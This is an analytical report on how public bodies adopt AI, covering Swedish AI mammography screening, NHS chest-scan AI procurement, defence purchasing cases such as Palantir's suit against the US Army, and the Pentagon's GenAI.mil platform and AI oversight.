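The share of cancers found at screening was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, with AI and 5.0/(5.0 + 1.76), or about 74%, with two readers. Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women that AI found at screening, since there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would probably have gone undetected until a later screening, or perhaps for good.

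Finding these cancers early could still save lives, since most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The cancer prevention experts take this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is reasonable, but cancers that grow too slowly to cause harm would also tend to be small when found. Researchers would need to track deaths for much longer to settle the question.

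Radiologists using AI within Sweden's existing health system did 44% less reading, with no sign of worse care. This is the strongest evidence that AI can benefit a public service before anyone reforms it.

### Whether the screening rules changed

Sweden's regions run its health services, so each can decide how to read its mammograms. In September 2024, before the final results, an advisory council in the southern region of Skåne considered whether AI and one radiologist could replace two. Region Skåne's *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024) concludes that they could. The council relied on seven studies, including two large Swedish ones, one of them randomised.

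A May 2025 presentation by Sjödin (2025) lists Skåne, Värmland, Halland and several other regions as planning to introduce AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that many regions had since begun, and that starting was easy because they mainly had to connect the software to their existing computer systems.

National rules have changed more slowly. Skåne's council noted that the National Board of Health and Welfare's latest recommendation, from 2023, described AI only as a possible future development. *Responsible Use of AI in breast cancer screening*, by AI Sweden, a national centre for applied AI, lists insufficient guidance from national agencies among the barriers to using AI. AI Sweden set up a project running to April 2026 to help the board develop such guidance.

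In Italy, ten scientific societies wrote guidelines under which AI decides whether one radiologist or two should read a mammogram, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. Il Sole 24 Ore describes this as a first for Europe.

These changes give the causal claim some support, and they come with a kind of evidence that most cases lack. Skåne's council named the research that persuaded it. But the new rule mainly permits use of the tool. It doesn't change how a region sets budgets, hires staff or pays for care, so it is a small reform at most.

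The council's cost figures also help explain why bigger changes may not follow. The council compared prices under several assumptions, and AI saved money under none of them. A radiologist reads a normal mammogram so quickly that a second reading costs less than the software. AI does give the region's scarce specialists some time back, which they could use to examine women with symptoms. Whether patients notice a difference will depend on what managers ask those radiologists to do, and the trial didn't measure that.

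### Two government offices in Brazil

Office work is harder to test because no later event, like an interval cancer in screening, shows whether a finished report was any good. Staff often estimate in surveys how many minutes an AI assistant saves them. The results from the Hawaiian clinicians give reason to doubt such estimates, and even an accurate count of minutes wouldn't show that an office had decided more cases.

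*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) reports output figures instead. Gomes trained staff in two internal control offices of Brazil's Federal District government to use AI for drafting and summarising. Neither office had money for AI, so staff used the free versions of commercial products. The 20-hour course covered how the models work, how to write instructions for them, and data protection law.

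In the health department's office, the average time to process a case fell 18.2%, from 17.9 days in 2023 to about 14.7 days in 2024. In the economic development department's office, processing time fell by half in 2025 and staff wrote 85% more technical reports. These numbers come from the government's official case system, which is an advantage over a survey.

But Gomes has a large stake in the result. According to the paper, Gomes devised the method, taught the course, managed both offices and signed the report that provides the evidence for the first office. Gomes's superior signed the report for the second. Even if the figures are accurate, they could overstate AI's effect, because neither office had a comparison group.

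Other changes at the health office could explain some of its improvement in 2024. In August 2023 another department sent it a batch of delayed cases that were about to expire, and staff worked on their days off to finish them. A year without such an emergency might have gone better anyway. In October 2023 a decree created an advisory unit inside the office, and Gomes went on to lead the unit. The unit or its manager could also have contributed to the improvement.

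Speed and volume don't show whether the decisions were right. The economic development office reports that it examined matters worth $94.8 million, but that is their total value, not the amount the office saved. Staff there had to review every AI draft before sending it out, which is a useful safeguard but doesn't show how good the drafts were.

Gomes argues that lack of training, rather than weak technology, held these offices back. The two cases can't prove this, since staff got the training and the tools together. They do suggest that an office can make some complementary changes with very little money and without new purchasing rules. The course was open to staff from every department in the district, so the government could test the method by choosing at random which offices take the course first.

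## What case studies of buying and installing AI in the NHS found

The clinical trials measured what AI did once it was running. Before that, a hospital has to choose a tool, sign a contract and connect the tool to its computers. In the English NHS, these steps took much longer than planned. The best account of them comes from the AI Diagnostic Fund. According to the UK government's *£21 million to roll out artificial intelligence across the NHS*, the health secretary launched the fund in June 2023 to help hospitals treat people faster that winter.

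The fund paid for AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans (detailed cross-sectional images), mainly to find lung cancer sooner. It gave £21 million to 12 imaging networks, regional groups of hospitals that cooperate on scanning. The networks covered 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the NHS bodies that run general hospitals, so the funding averaged about £320,000 a trust.

Although the money came from the centre, this was still an edge use, because each network chose a tool for one kind of job and the NHS's general rules stayed the same. The central money mattered because lack of funding had been a major barrier to diagnostic AI, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR response to the announcement of an AI Diagnostics Fund*. Any benefit to patients would therefore come before reform, but only after the centre had provided the money.

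### The plan and the actual dates

*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed the programme from March to September 2024. It drew on 51 interviews, observation of 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents. It covered ten of the 12 networks and examined three closely, with two trusts in each.

A case study like this can show the order of events and who was waiting for whom. For example, the evaluators saw a trust's safety officer join an extended project meeting so that the trust could approve its safety documents sooner. A statistical comparison of trusts would not have included that detail. But this case study can't show how many weeks each obstacle added, because several obstacles overlapped and there was no similar network without them to compare.

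The sample may also make the programme look better than it was. One of the two missing networks did not take part because it was having so much trouble installing its AI. Most interviewees were closely involved in the project, and the evaluators accept that they may have missed colleagues with less positive views.

NHS England, which ran the programme, expected networks to sign contracts in November 2023 and hospitals to start using the tools in December. The table shows what happened in the three networks the evaluators studied closely.

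| | Contract signed | Tools in use at the trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
| First network | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
| Second network | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |
| Third network | September 2024 | January 2025 |

The first trusts in these networks started nine, seven and thirteen months late, a total of 29 months. Late contracts account for 20 of those months and slow installation for the other nine, so faster purchasing alone would not have kept the networks on schedule. The network that signed first then took six months to get a tool running, while the second took two.

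Across the whole programme, the tools were working in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025. A third of the trusts were still waiting 18 months after the planned start.

### What took the time

To join a national approved list, the suppliers had already provided evidence on cybersecurity, data protection and compliance with medical-device rules. Each of the ten networks then ran its own competition and received between four and nine bids, with an average of 6.6. Their panels must have assessed about 66 bids in total, from 16 suppliers. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* that nine of the ten networks had chosen a supplier by the end of the study, and that all nine had picked one of the same two companies.

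Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Suppliers sent large amounts of technical material but seldom explained how their product would work with the local hospitals' computer systems. Some networks asked members to score only the parts that matched their expertise. Panel members thought a demonstration on their own hospital's systems would have helped.

The networks also weighted quality and price differently. Quality made up between 40% and 80% of a bid's score, and price between 20% and 50%. These differences can change which bid wins. Suppose one bid gets 90 for quality and 50 for price, while a rival gets 70 and 85. The first bid wins by 82 to 73 if quality counts for 80% and price for 20%, but the rival wins by 77.5 to 70 if quality and price count equally. In practice, most networks chose a supplier that came first on quality and did less well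 on price.

Every network then heard from losing bidders, which slowed the contracts down. Some bidders wanted feedback for their next bid, while others suggested bias or raised legal challenges. Several network staff had never dealt with a challenge before. The OECD found that procurement officials fear such challenges, and that fear is evidently realistic.

After choosing a supplier, a network couldn't sign a contract for its trusts, because they have their own purchasing powers. Some networks had one trust negotiate a contract that the others agreed to adopt, while in other networks every trust did its own contracting. Sorting out the contracting added several weeks.

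Engineers then had to connect the AI to two hospital systems, one that manages radiology appointments and reports and another that stores the images. Trusts had bought these from different companies, so engineers often had to repeat the work at each trust. One network had already given all its trusts the same systems and could do much of the work once. Another used the AI programme as an opportunity to move its trusts to a shared image store, which delayed the AI but should make the next tool easier to install. This offers some support for the causal claim, since an edge use helped bring about a wider change, although the change was to regional computer systems and the general rules stayed the same.

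Every trust also had its own safety and data-protection approvals. Many wouldn't or couldn't accept forms in another trust's format, even for the same product, and some approval committees met only occasionally. This resembles the long chain of approvals that Pressman and Wildavsky described, except that here dozens of organisations each had to decide the same question.

Busy staff had to do all of this work. The fund's original timetable scheduled the crucial steps for winter, when hospitals are fullest, so the pressure that made AI attractive also left them little time to install it. Trusts with a dedicated project manager found the work much easier. At other trusts, radiologists and IT staff arranged the meetings and chased the paperwork on top of their normal jobs.

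Senior doctors in some networks wanted to know who would be accountable if a patient's disease went unnoticed, but the training sessions didn't address this.

### Sorting the causes with NASSS

The evaluators organised these causes with the NASSS framework (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability), which Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published in 2017. Its users judge whether each of seven areas affecting a new health technology is simple, complicated or complex. Greenhalgh's group found that technologies that were complex in many areas rarely became part of ordinary care.

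| Area | What it covers | Example from the chest-scan programme |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The illness and how predictable it is | Suspected lung cancer, and in some networks fractures or misplaced feeding tubes |
| Technology | The tool and the knowledge needed to use it | Different image systems at different trusts |
| Value | Who benefits, and whether the tool is worth its cost | Hopes of shorter backlogs, but poor data for checking them |
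| Adopters | Staff, patients and carers | Doctors' worries about accountability |
| Organisation | Capacity to change and the work involved | Separate approvals, and too few project managers |
| Wider system | Policy, regulation and money | National funding with a very short deadline |
| Change over time | Whether the tool and the service can adapt | Too early to study, because the tools arrived so late |

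NASSS is useful as a checklist, because a minister who thinks only about the technology would miss five or six of the rows. But it doesn't show which cause mattered most, and some causes fit in several rows. For instance, separate approvals look like an organisational problem, but they exist because the wider system gives each trust so much independence.

Most of these obstacles could have been removed without central reform in the usual sense. For example, trusts could have accepted one another's safety forms without a change in the law. But a single trust couldn't fix the problem because it had no say over its neighbours, and the networks, which were best placed to fix it, lacked the authority.

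### What better purchasing frameworks could fix

One proposed remedy is to do more of the shared work before any hospital starts buying. The NHS already does some of this through framework agreements, in which a host organisation approves suppliers in advance and sets the terms on which hospitals can buy from them. According to Evans, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation*, about £25 billion of the £30 billion the NHS spends each year on outside products and services goes through these frameworks. More than 1,200 frameworks existed before the NHS began to consolidate them under 20 accredited hosts.

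Evans and colleagues drew on a workshop of AI suppliers, clinicians, regulators and procurement staff, who described the same duplication that the chest-scan networks met. Hospitals alter the national forms to suit their own attitude to risk, then keep the changes to themselves because they don't want to be seen doing things differently from other hospitals. Suppliers, many of them small companies, have to answer similar questions repeatedly.

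Fixed-term frameworks can also shut out new products, because they accept suppliers only at the start and new companies enter the market every few months. An open framework lets suppliers apply at intervals, and a dynamic purchasing system lets them apply at almost any time, but both can cost the host more to run.

Evans and colleagues propose that frameworks hold each supplier's safety, data-protection and clinical evidence in one place for every buyer to use. They also want frameworks to specify what a product should achieve, and to cover clinical problems rather than types of technology, so that a hospital with slow X-ray reporting could compare AI with simpler solutions. Finally, they propose involving procurement staff from the start, because clinicians often choose a product before they learn the purchasing rules.

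Shared evidence would probably save the most work, but only if hospitals trusted it. Trusts ran their own checks on the chest-scan suppliers even though the suppliers had already passed a national one. The proposals come from people's impressions at one workshop, and some authors work for companies that sell digital products to the NHS. Nobody has yet tested the proposals by comparing hospitals that use the new kind of framework with hospitals that don't.

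The most encouraging example in the case studies is AI that helps doctors read stroke patients' brain scans. In March 2022 the NHS opened a framework for buying these tools, with central funding, and all 107 stroke centres in England eventually adopted one. It is hard to separate the framework's effect from that of the funding, because they came together. The chest-scan programme also had central funding and approved suppliers, but it was still late.

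### What the tools achieved

Because of the delays, the first evaluation couldn't measure any effect on patients. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025) set out a plan for the second phase to study three trusts in depth and up to nine others in less detail. Three of the researchers described the results in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026).

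The AI usually looked for signs of disease on X-rays and moved suspicious ones to the front of the queue for a person to read. Where the researchers could measure this, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images that turned out to be highly suspicious for cancer. Staff generally liked having a second check. But the effects on patients' care varied, with follow-up rising at some trusts and falling at others, and the researchers couldn't tell why.

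They found that costs were lower than before and that patients' health was slightly better, which would normally make the decision easy. Health economists divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings, measured in quality-adjusted life years (years of life, with a year in poor health counting for less):

cost per year gained = change in cost/change in quality-adjusted life years

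If a tool saves money and improves health even slightly, it is better on both counts, and there is no need to calculate the cost per unit of health gained. Here, though, the health gain was negligible, so the case for the AI depends almost entirely on the savings. The savings figures are unreliable because trusts reconstructed their installation costs afterwards and left notable gaps.

The savings also come from a before-and-after comparison, so they may not all be due to the AI. Some networks were reorganising their reporting or introducing standard codes at about the same time, and Ramsay and colleagues found that some of these changes were cutting backlogs before the AI was in use. Studies in this field often leave out costs. Nearly all of 31 studies of AI in radiology found it cost-effective, but fewer than half counted the cost of adopting it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost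 of AI, and finding its breakeven point*.

A randomised trial in five NHS trusts provides clearer and less favourable evidence on using AI to sort X-rays. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, found that AI prioritisation had no significant effect on the lung cancer pathway for patients whose X-rays came from primary care, such as through a family doctor's referral. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reports that the AI sped up radiologists' reports but that patients didn't get a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner. The trial left the rest of the pathway unchanged, so this looks like the bottleneck problem again, since a patient whose X-ray is read sooner may still have to wait for a CT scan. The Nuffield Trust researchers likewise saw better results at trusts without serious shortages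 of CT capacity.

That is bad news for the programme, because eight of the ten networks in the first evaluation had planned to use AI for sorting. Staff also had to finish their own reading before they looked at the AI's result, so the AI couldn't replace any of them, whereas it could replace one of two readers in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

Some hospitals are much more enthusiastic. Phillips, *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*, describes large cuts in waiting times and quotes staff who called the results "phenomenal". They may be right about their own hospital, but the effects differed so much between trusts that it would be a mistake to expect the same everywhere.

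The government decided to expand the programme anyway, announcing £20 million in June 2026 to bring chest X-ray AI to every trust in England by 2029. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* reports that radiologists take an average of four days to analyse scans with AI, against eight days "for the most complex cases previously". As worded, this compares an average with the hardest cases, so almost any tool would appear to save time. The figures come from 25 trusts, according to LBC.

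Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the AI was in everyday use at 64 trusts and supported one in three chest X-rays in England. The NHS has mostly absorbed the tools, but there is much less evidence that they help patients. Many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor the tools' effects, and the researchers told the Nuffield Trust that this didn't seem to have influenced which trusts got funding.

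### The National Programme for IT

A single national competition could have replaced the ten separate ones, which produced only two winning companies between them. England had already tried a similar national approach on a far larger scale. In 2002 the government launched the National Programme for IT, which was supposed to give every patient an electronic record that staff across the NHS could use. It also included a national computer network, electronic prescriptions, online booking of hospital appointments and digital storage of scans.

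The Department of Health divided England into five regions and hired one main supplier for each. It had signed the contracts by early 2004, which was fast for such a large purchase. But the hospitals that would have to use the new records systems hadn't chosen them and weren't parties to the contracts.

The hospital records largely failed. Software arrived years late, and hospitals worked in too many different ways for one standard product to suit them all. Accenture, which had two of the five regions, agreed to leave the programme in 2006, and the department ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008. In 2011 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, concluded that the £2.7 billion spent so far on detailed care records had not been value for money. That September, the government announced it would dismantle the programme. Two years later, Parliament's Public Accounts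 Committee put the programme's expected total cost at £9.8 billion.

Other parts survived, including the national network, the electronic prescription service and the central system that lets NHS organisations exchange patient information. Digital imaging was perhaps the clearest success. By the end of 2007 every acute trust in England could store X-rays and other scans on computers instead of film. Working products already existed, and an X-ray is much the same in every hospital, so trusts had less to disagree about than they did with patient records, which affect how nearly everyone in a hospital works.

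The national programme bought quickly, then spent years trying to fit its records systems to hospitals that hadn't asked for them. The chest-scan networks got tools that their own panels had chosen, but they repeated one another's work and started late. The two programmes differ too much in size, technology and period to show whether central direction or local choice works better in general.

Local choice did limit the harm from mistakes. When one trust's AI supplier went bankrupt, that trust had to stop using the tool, but others could carry on with theirs. By contrast, a regional supplier's departure from the national programme caused problems for every hospital waiting for its software.

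The hospitals' image stores also connect the two programmes. After the national imaging contracts ended in the 2010s, trusts bought their own replacements, often from different companies. That is one reason engineers installing chest-scan AI in 2024 had to repeat the work at each trust.

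## What defence case histories show

Armed forces have many of the purchasing problems that delayed the NHS's chest-scan tools, but they have a stronger reason to overcome them, because an army that ignores a useful technology may have to fight an enemy that has adopted it. Defence ministries also have large budgets, and some have special purchasing powers. The US Defense Department can pay for prototypes through "other transactions", agreements exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules, and units at war can submit urgent requests for equipment.

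These advantages are weaker than they look. An army at peace can go for decades without finding out that its software is worse than a rival's. A large budget can keep a bad system in use, since nobody has to replace it to save money. Special purchasing powers are exemptions, so they leave the general rules in place.

Defence also has obstacles of its own. Defense News (2019) reports that the Pentagon can take up to a decade just to write the requirements for a new system, which then bind the programme even if better technology has appeared. A tool approved for ordinary office computers may need separate approval for classified networks. Newcomers have to learn purchasing rules that a few established contractors already know well. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, recalled in 2011 that everyone had told the company to stay away from Washington, according to the Los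 Angeles Times' *Palantir wins bid to build Army intelligence system* (2019).

### Palantir's suit against the US Army

Palantir later forced the US Army to change a major purchase, probably the clearest case of an outsider doing so. The dispute concerned the Distributed Common Ground System-Army, which combines intelligence about enemy movements, terrain and weather. Soldiers complained that it was too complicated. Palantir sold a data-analysis platform called Gotham that did much of the same work, and some units obtained the company's software through an urgent request, to map roadside bombs and track intelligence about them. The software succeeded in those units and others asked for it, but the Army blocked their orders, according to Defense News.

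In December 2015 the Army invited bids for a new version of its system. It wanted a single contractor to develop the software and make all the parts work together. Palantir complained that this excluded companies with a finished product to sell.

The company relied on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which Congress had passed in 1994. The Act tells agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". Before asking for bids, an agency must research the market and determine whether any commercial product meets at least one of three conditions:

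1. It meets the agency's requirements.
2. It could meet them if the supplier modified the product.
3. It could meet them if the agency modified the requirements to a reasonable extent.

Palantir lost its first challenge to the Army's plan. GAO, the congressional audit office, also rules on complaints about federal contracts, and in *Palantir USG, Inc* (2016) its lawyers found that the Army had done enough research and had a reasonable basis for its plan. The Army wanted one company to be responsible for the whole system. If it bought a platform from Palantir and hired someone else to connect the other parts, the government would bear the risk that they didn't fit together. That was a sensible worry, as the NHS later found with its chest-scan tools.

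Palantir then sued in the Court of Federal Claims and won. In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016), the judge barred the Army from awarding the contract until it complied with the 1994 Act. The government appealed and lost in September 2018.

The Federal Circuit's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018) describes how the Army decided whether to buy a software system as a commercial product. Two studies for the Army, in 2014 and 2015, had recommended combining commercial software with custom development. In a July 2015 report, the Army nevertheless concluded that it could not buy the system commercially. It listed three features as unavailable but gave no evidence and did not discuss whether a commercial product could be modified to provide them. The Army wrote a fuller justification only on 1 July 2016, the day after Palantir sued.

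GAO and the courts mainly disagreed about how much the Army had to explain. GAO deferred to the Army's judgement about its own needs. The appeal judges also accepted that agencies have wide discretion, but found no sign that the Army had used its research to answer the question in the Act. They didn't rule that Palantir's product was better, and nobody ordered the Army to buy it.

### What the Army bought

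The Army started again before the appeal was over. In March 2018 it chose Palantir and Raytheon, an established defence contractor, to supply competing products under a contract worth up to $876 million over ten years, according to C4ISRNET (2018). Soldiers tested both products and told the companies what to change. Some parachuted with laptops running Palantir's software. A year later the Army picked Palantir for the first order.

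That order was worth about $20 million, or 2% of the contract's maximum value, so headlines about an $800 million victory were premature. But more work followed. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir, BAE Share $823M Contract Award with Army* describes a second contract, under which Palantir and BAE Systems would compete for orders over seven years. Sharecast's *Palantir elbows out BAE Systems and Raytheon for U.S. Army contract* attributes Palantir's later success to the 2016 lawsuit.

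The case supports part of the causal claim, since soldiers used a tool, other soldiers wanted it, and a rival company made the Army reconsider. The court's order is unusually good evidence of influence, because the Army couldn't have signed its original contract without complying with the order. Doug Philippone, who ran Palantir's defence business, went further and credited the lawsuit with transforming how the Army buys, but he had an interest in saying so. Members of Congress had also been attacking the old system since at least 2013, and in other programmes too, the Army was starting to test commercial products before buying them.

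But the general rule that Palantir used was already 22 years old, so the outsider relied on an earlier central reform. Inside Government Contracts (2018) called the provision "largely-overlooked", and Arnold & Porter (2018), a law firm, noted that agencies often kept ordering custom products when they could have bought commercial ones. Arnold & Porter also found that the paperwork for commercial purchases had multiplied since 1994, which looks like a case of Pahlka's cascade of rigidity. Palantir's lawsuit made officials take the old reform more seriously.

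Few outsiders could have done the same. Palantir's lawyers on the appeal included Theodore Olson and David Boies, two of the most famous litigators in the United States. A small company with an equally good product might have given up after losing at GAO, or never complained for fear of annoying its only customer.

### SpaceX's suit against the Air Force

SpaceX sued the US Air Force in April 2014, two years before Palantir sued the Army. The Air Force had agreed to buy 36 rocket cores (the main stages of launch rockets) from United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, without holding a competition. SpaceX argued that the Air Force should have let it compete.

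The court never decided that question because SpaceX dropped the suit in January 2015. The Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition and finish checking that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket was safe enough for military satellites. It certified the rocket that May. In April 2016 SpaceX won its first contract under the new arrangement, an $82.7 million launch of a navigation satellite, with no bid from United Launch Alliance.

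Here too, change had begun at the top before the lawsuit. In 2012 the Pentagon decided to let new companies compete for some launches, and the Air Force had already begun checking SpaceX's rocket when the company sued. The lawsuit may therefore have sped up a change that was coming anyway. SpaceX also settled, so there was no ruling for other companies to use, whereas Palantir's victory applies to any agency that neglects the 1994 Act.

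SpaceX and Palantir were both selling things the military already bought from other suppliers. A company can sue over an unfair competition for a contract, but it can't easily sue because an army hasn't thought of a use for its product. These cases are therefore more useful for understanding how new suppliers enter an existing market than how armed forces discover new uses for AI.

### Ukraine's front-line purchases

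Ukraine comes closer to what the causal claim predicts. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, soldiers, volunteers and charities bought large numbers of small civilian drones without waiting for the defence ministry. Units used the drones to find targets and later to attack them. Volunteers had also worked with soldiers to build Delta, software that combines reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared map.

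Ukraine changed its general rules afterwards. In 2023 the government formally adopted Delta for its armed forces. It also eased military approval of new drones and let manufacturers earn up to 25% profit on state drone contracts. In 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. In 2025 the government began giving brigades monthly funds to buy their own drones. Another scheme gave units points for confirmed hits on Russian targets, and units could spend these points on equipment in an online marketplace.

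These are central reforms, since they changed purchasing, budgets and lines of authority. Their details suggest that front-line use influenced them. Ukraine's government gave brigades money to choose their own drones, much as they had been doing with donations. The war could have caused both the improvised purchases and the reforms, and it must explain much of the speed. But war doesn't necessarily decentralise purchasing. In the Second World War, the United States set up the War Production Board, which directed industry from Washington.

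The government kept some control. Central agencies continued to buy drones in bulk, and units had to submit video of their attacks for checking to earn points. This gave officials in Kyiv far more information about what each unit was doing. Kraemer and King would probably call this reinforcement, even though the units also gained something.

Front-line purchasing also caused problems. Units with famous commanders or good fundraisers could get more equipment than their neighbours, and units that bought whatever they could find had to maintain many kinds of drone. Soldiers at war may accept those problems because they learn within days whether a drone works. An office that processes pension claims gets much slower feedback, so it would be rash to expect events there to follow the same sequence as in Ukraine.

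Ukraine's experience also affected the US military. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth let lower-level commanders buy small drones and told the services to treat them more like ammunition than aircraft. In his memo, he cited the casualties drones had caused in Ukraine. The causal claim requires this kind of evidence, although the front-line drone use was in a different army.

### Rules and use at the Pentagon

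The drone memo was part of a wider reform of American defence purchasing. In March 2025 Hegseth made a faster route the default for buying software. In April President Trump ordered the department to prefer commercial products, as the law had required since 1994. In November Hegseth announced that executives overseeing groups of related programmes would get more freedom to make trade-offs between them.

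The department opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, in December 2025. The rules therefore changed before the main use of generative AI began. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) links the addition of new models to a "commercial-first" purchasing strategy. The department also required staff to use the platform, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026).

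Some staff used generative AI before GenAI.mil. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), the senior official James Mazol recalls that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using it when Trump's second term began. They relied on what he called "homebrew" models from the Air Force's research laboratory and elsewhere. These early experiments may have persuaded leaders that staff would use a bigger platform, but Mazol mainly presents them as something the department has moved past. Even if they prompted GenAI.mil, it took a central decision to reach twenty times as many people.

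The order is less clear for software development. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes a 37-page instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. It encourages the department's organisations to use AI for writing and modernising software, but under the following conditions:

- Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI generates or changes.
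- AI-generated code goes through the same reviews and security tests as code that people write, and a person must approve any changes to functions that are critical for safety or security.
- Teams keep a record of the models, versions and important datasets they used.
- Staff can't put the department's non-public code into AI tools that it hasn't approved.

Programmers everywhere had been using AI for years by then, so use almost certainly came before the rules here. The ban on unapproved tools makes sense only if officials thought staff might use them. This slightly supports the causal claim, because the spread of a tool led the centre to write a general rule. But the rule mostly fits AI into existing procedures, so security review could become the bottleneck, especially if AI gives reviewers more to read.

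A unit that tests defences against drones shows how a central rule and local use of AI can help each other. In *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026), Brigadier General Matthew Ross describes putting all the unit's test results in one place and using AI agents to compare products. Ross can ask for a radar that detects small drones up to four kilometres away and costs no more than $15,000, and get a ranked table of those the military has tested.

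The comparison depends on common test standards, which the department had adopted earlier in 2026 so that testers would measure the same things each time. Ross can also search ten years of results, but most of those tests predate the standards, and a ranking that mixes old and new results may be misleading. Ross said the unit would decide what to buy from its latest exercise in "days, not weeks". That would be a gain if the equipment turned out to be good, which nobody could yet know.

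### What GenAI.mil's user numbers show

Officials have announced large user numbers for GenAI.mil, but the figures don't agree. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users in June. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gave almost 1.7 million users at the start of July. Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and that only about 500,000 did so nearly every day. June's "daily" figure therefore looks like a mistake. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly number larger than Mazol's total.

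The officials may have used different dates or definitions. Even the lowest figure, half a million regular users within a year, shows that a huge institution can spread a tool quickly when its leaders want to.

But logins are poor evidence of benefit, especially when staff have orders to log in. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says that team members must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official reasonably wanted to make them learn, but the rule would increase their use of AI whether or not it improved their work.

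Login figures do not show whether AI saves the department time overall. Suppose that each of the 500,000 regular users saves 15 minutes a day. Together they would save 125,000 hours, equivalent to the daily work of more than 15,000 people. Now suppose that AI also makes documents longer, and that 1.7 million people each spend an extra five minutes a day reading them. That would take about 142,000 hours, so the department would lose time overall. Both assumptions are invented, but the login figures would be the same with or without the extra reading.

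Some uses are also hard to value. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using the platform to write reports for Congress. If nobody reads a report, producing it faster is a small saving, but if Congress relies on it to supervise the military, its accuracy and completeness matter much more than the time saved.

GenAI.mil has limits that don't show up in user numbers. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude on a home computer could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or use it inside an email inbox. The department says staff have created more than 100,000 agents, so some people may have better access than others, or the official may have had more capable agents in mind. The twelvefold difference is only one person's impression, but it suggests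 that some staff think the best tools are outside the institution.

Better evidence would compare similar units. Collins reports that the department has sent technical experts to help units including the 82nd Airborne Division use the platform. If the department chose at random which units got experts first, it could compare them with the units still waiting on how long they took to fill a supply request or plan an exercise, and how many mistakes they made. This would also show whether benefits depend more on the experts, a complementary change, than on access to the models.

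Greater use also requires more computing capacity. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", because the department doesn't have enough. Stanley wanted to match the size of each model to its task. A department that measured success by logins would have little reason to do that.

### Oversight fell behind

The department expanded its use of AI much faster than it expanded the office that was supposed to make that AI trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports that the department set out ethical principles in 2020 and a plan with 64 tasks in 2022. A new strategy in January 2026 called for an "AI first" fighting force and put speed ahead of almost everything else. By February, officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department.

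That same month, the office overseeing responsible AI had filled just three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports further GAO findings that the council coordinating this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete. Officials from four parts of the department said that while the council wasn't meeting, they had run into problems it could have helped with.

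These findings don't prove that the Defense Department's AI tools are unsafe. GAO examined only ten uses in detail, which can't represent all 378, and individual services have been setting up their own oversight. The department also agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. But it had created the central rules, posts and council years earlier and still didn't have enough people to carry out the work. Anyone who wants reform to come before adoption should therefore also consider whether the reforms will be staffed.

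### The break with Anthropic

Central leadership can withdraw a tool as well as supply one. By early 2026 the US military was using Anthropic's models on classified networks, including in Maven, a system that helps commands find objects in images and video. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The defence department insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes".

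When talks broke down, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department also dropped a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September and that he expected the rest to move by the end of the month.

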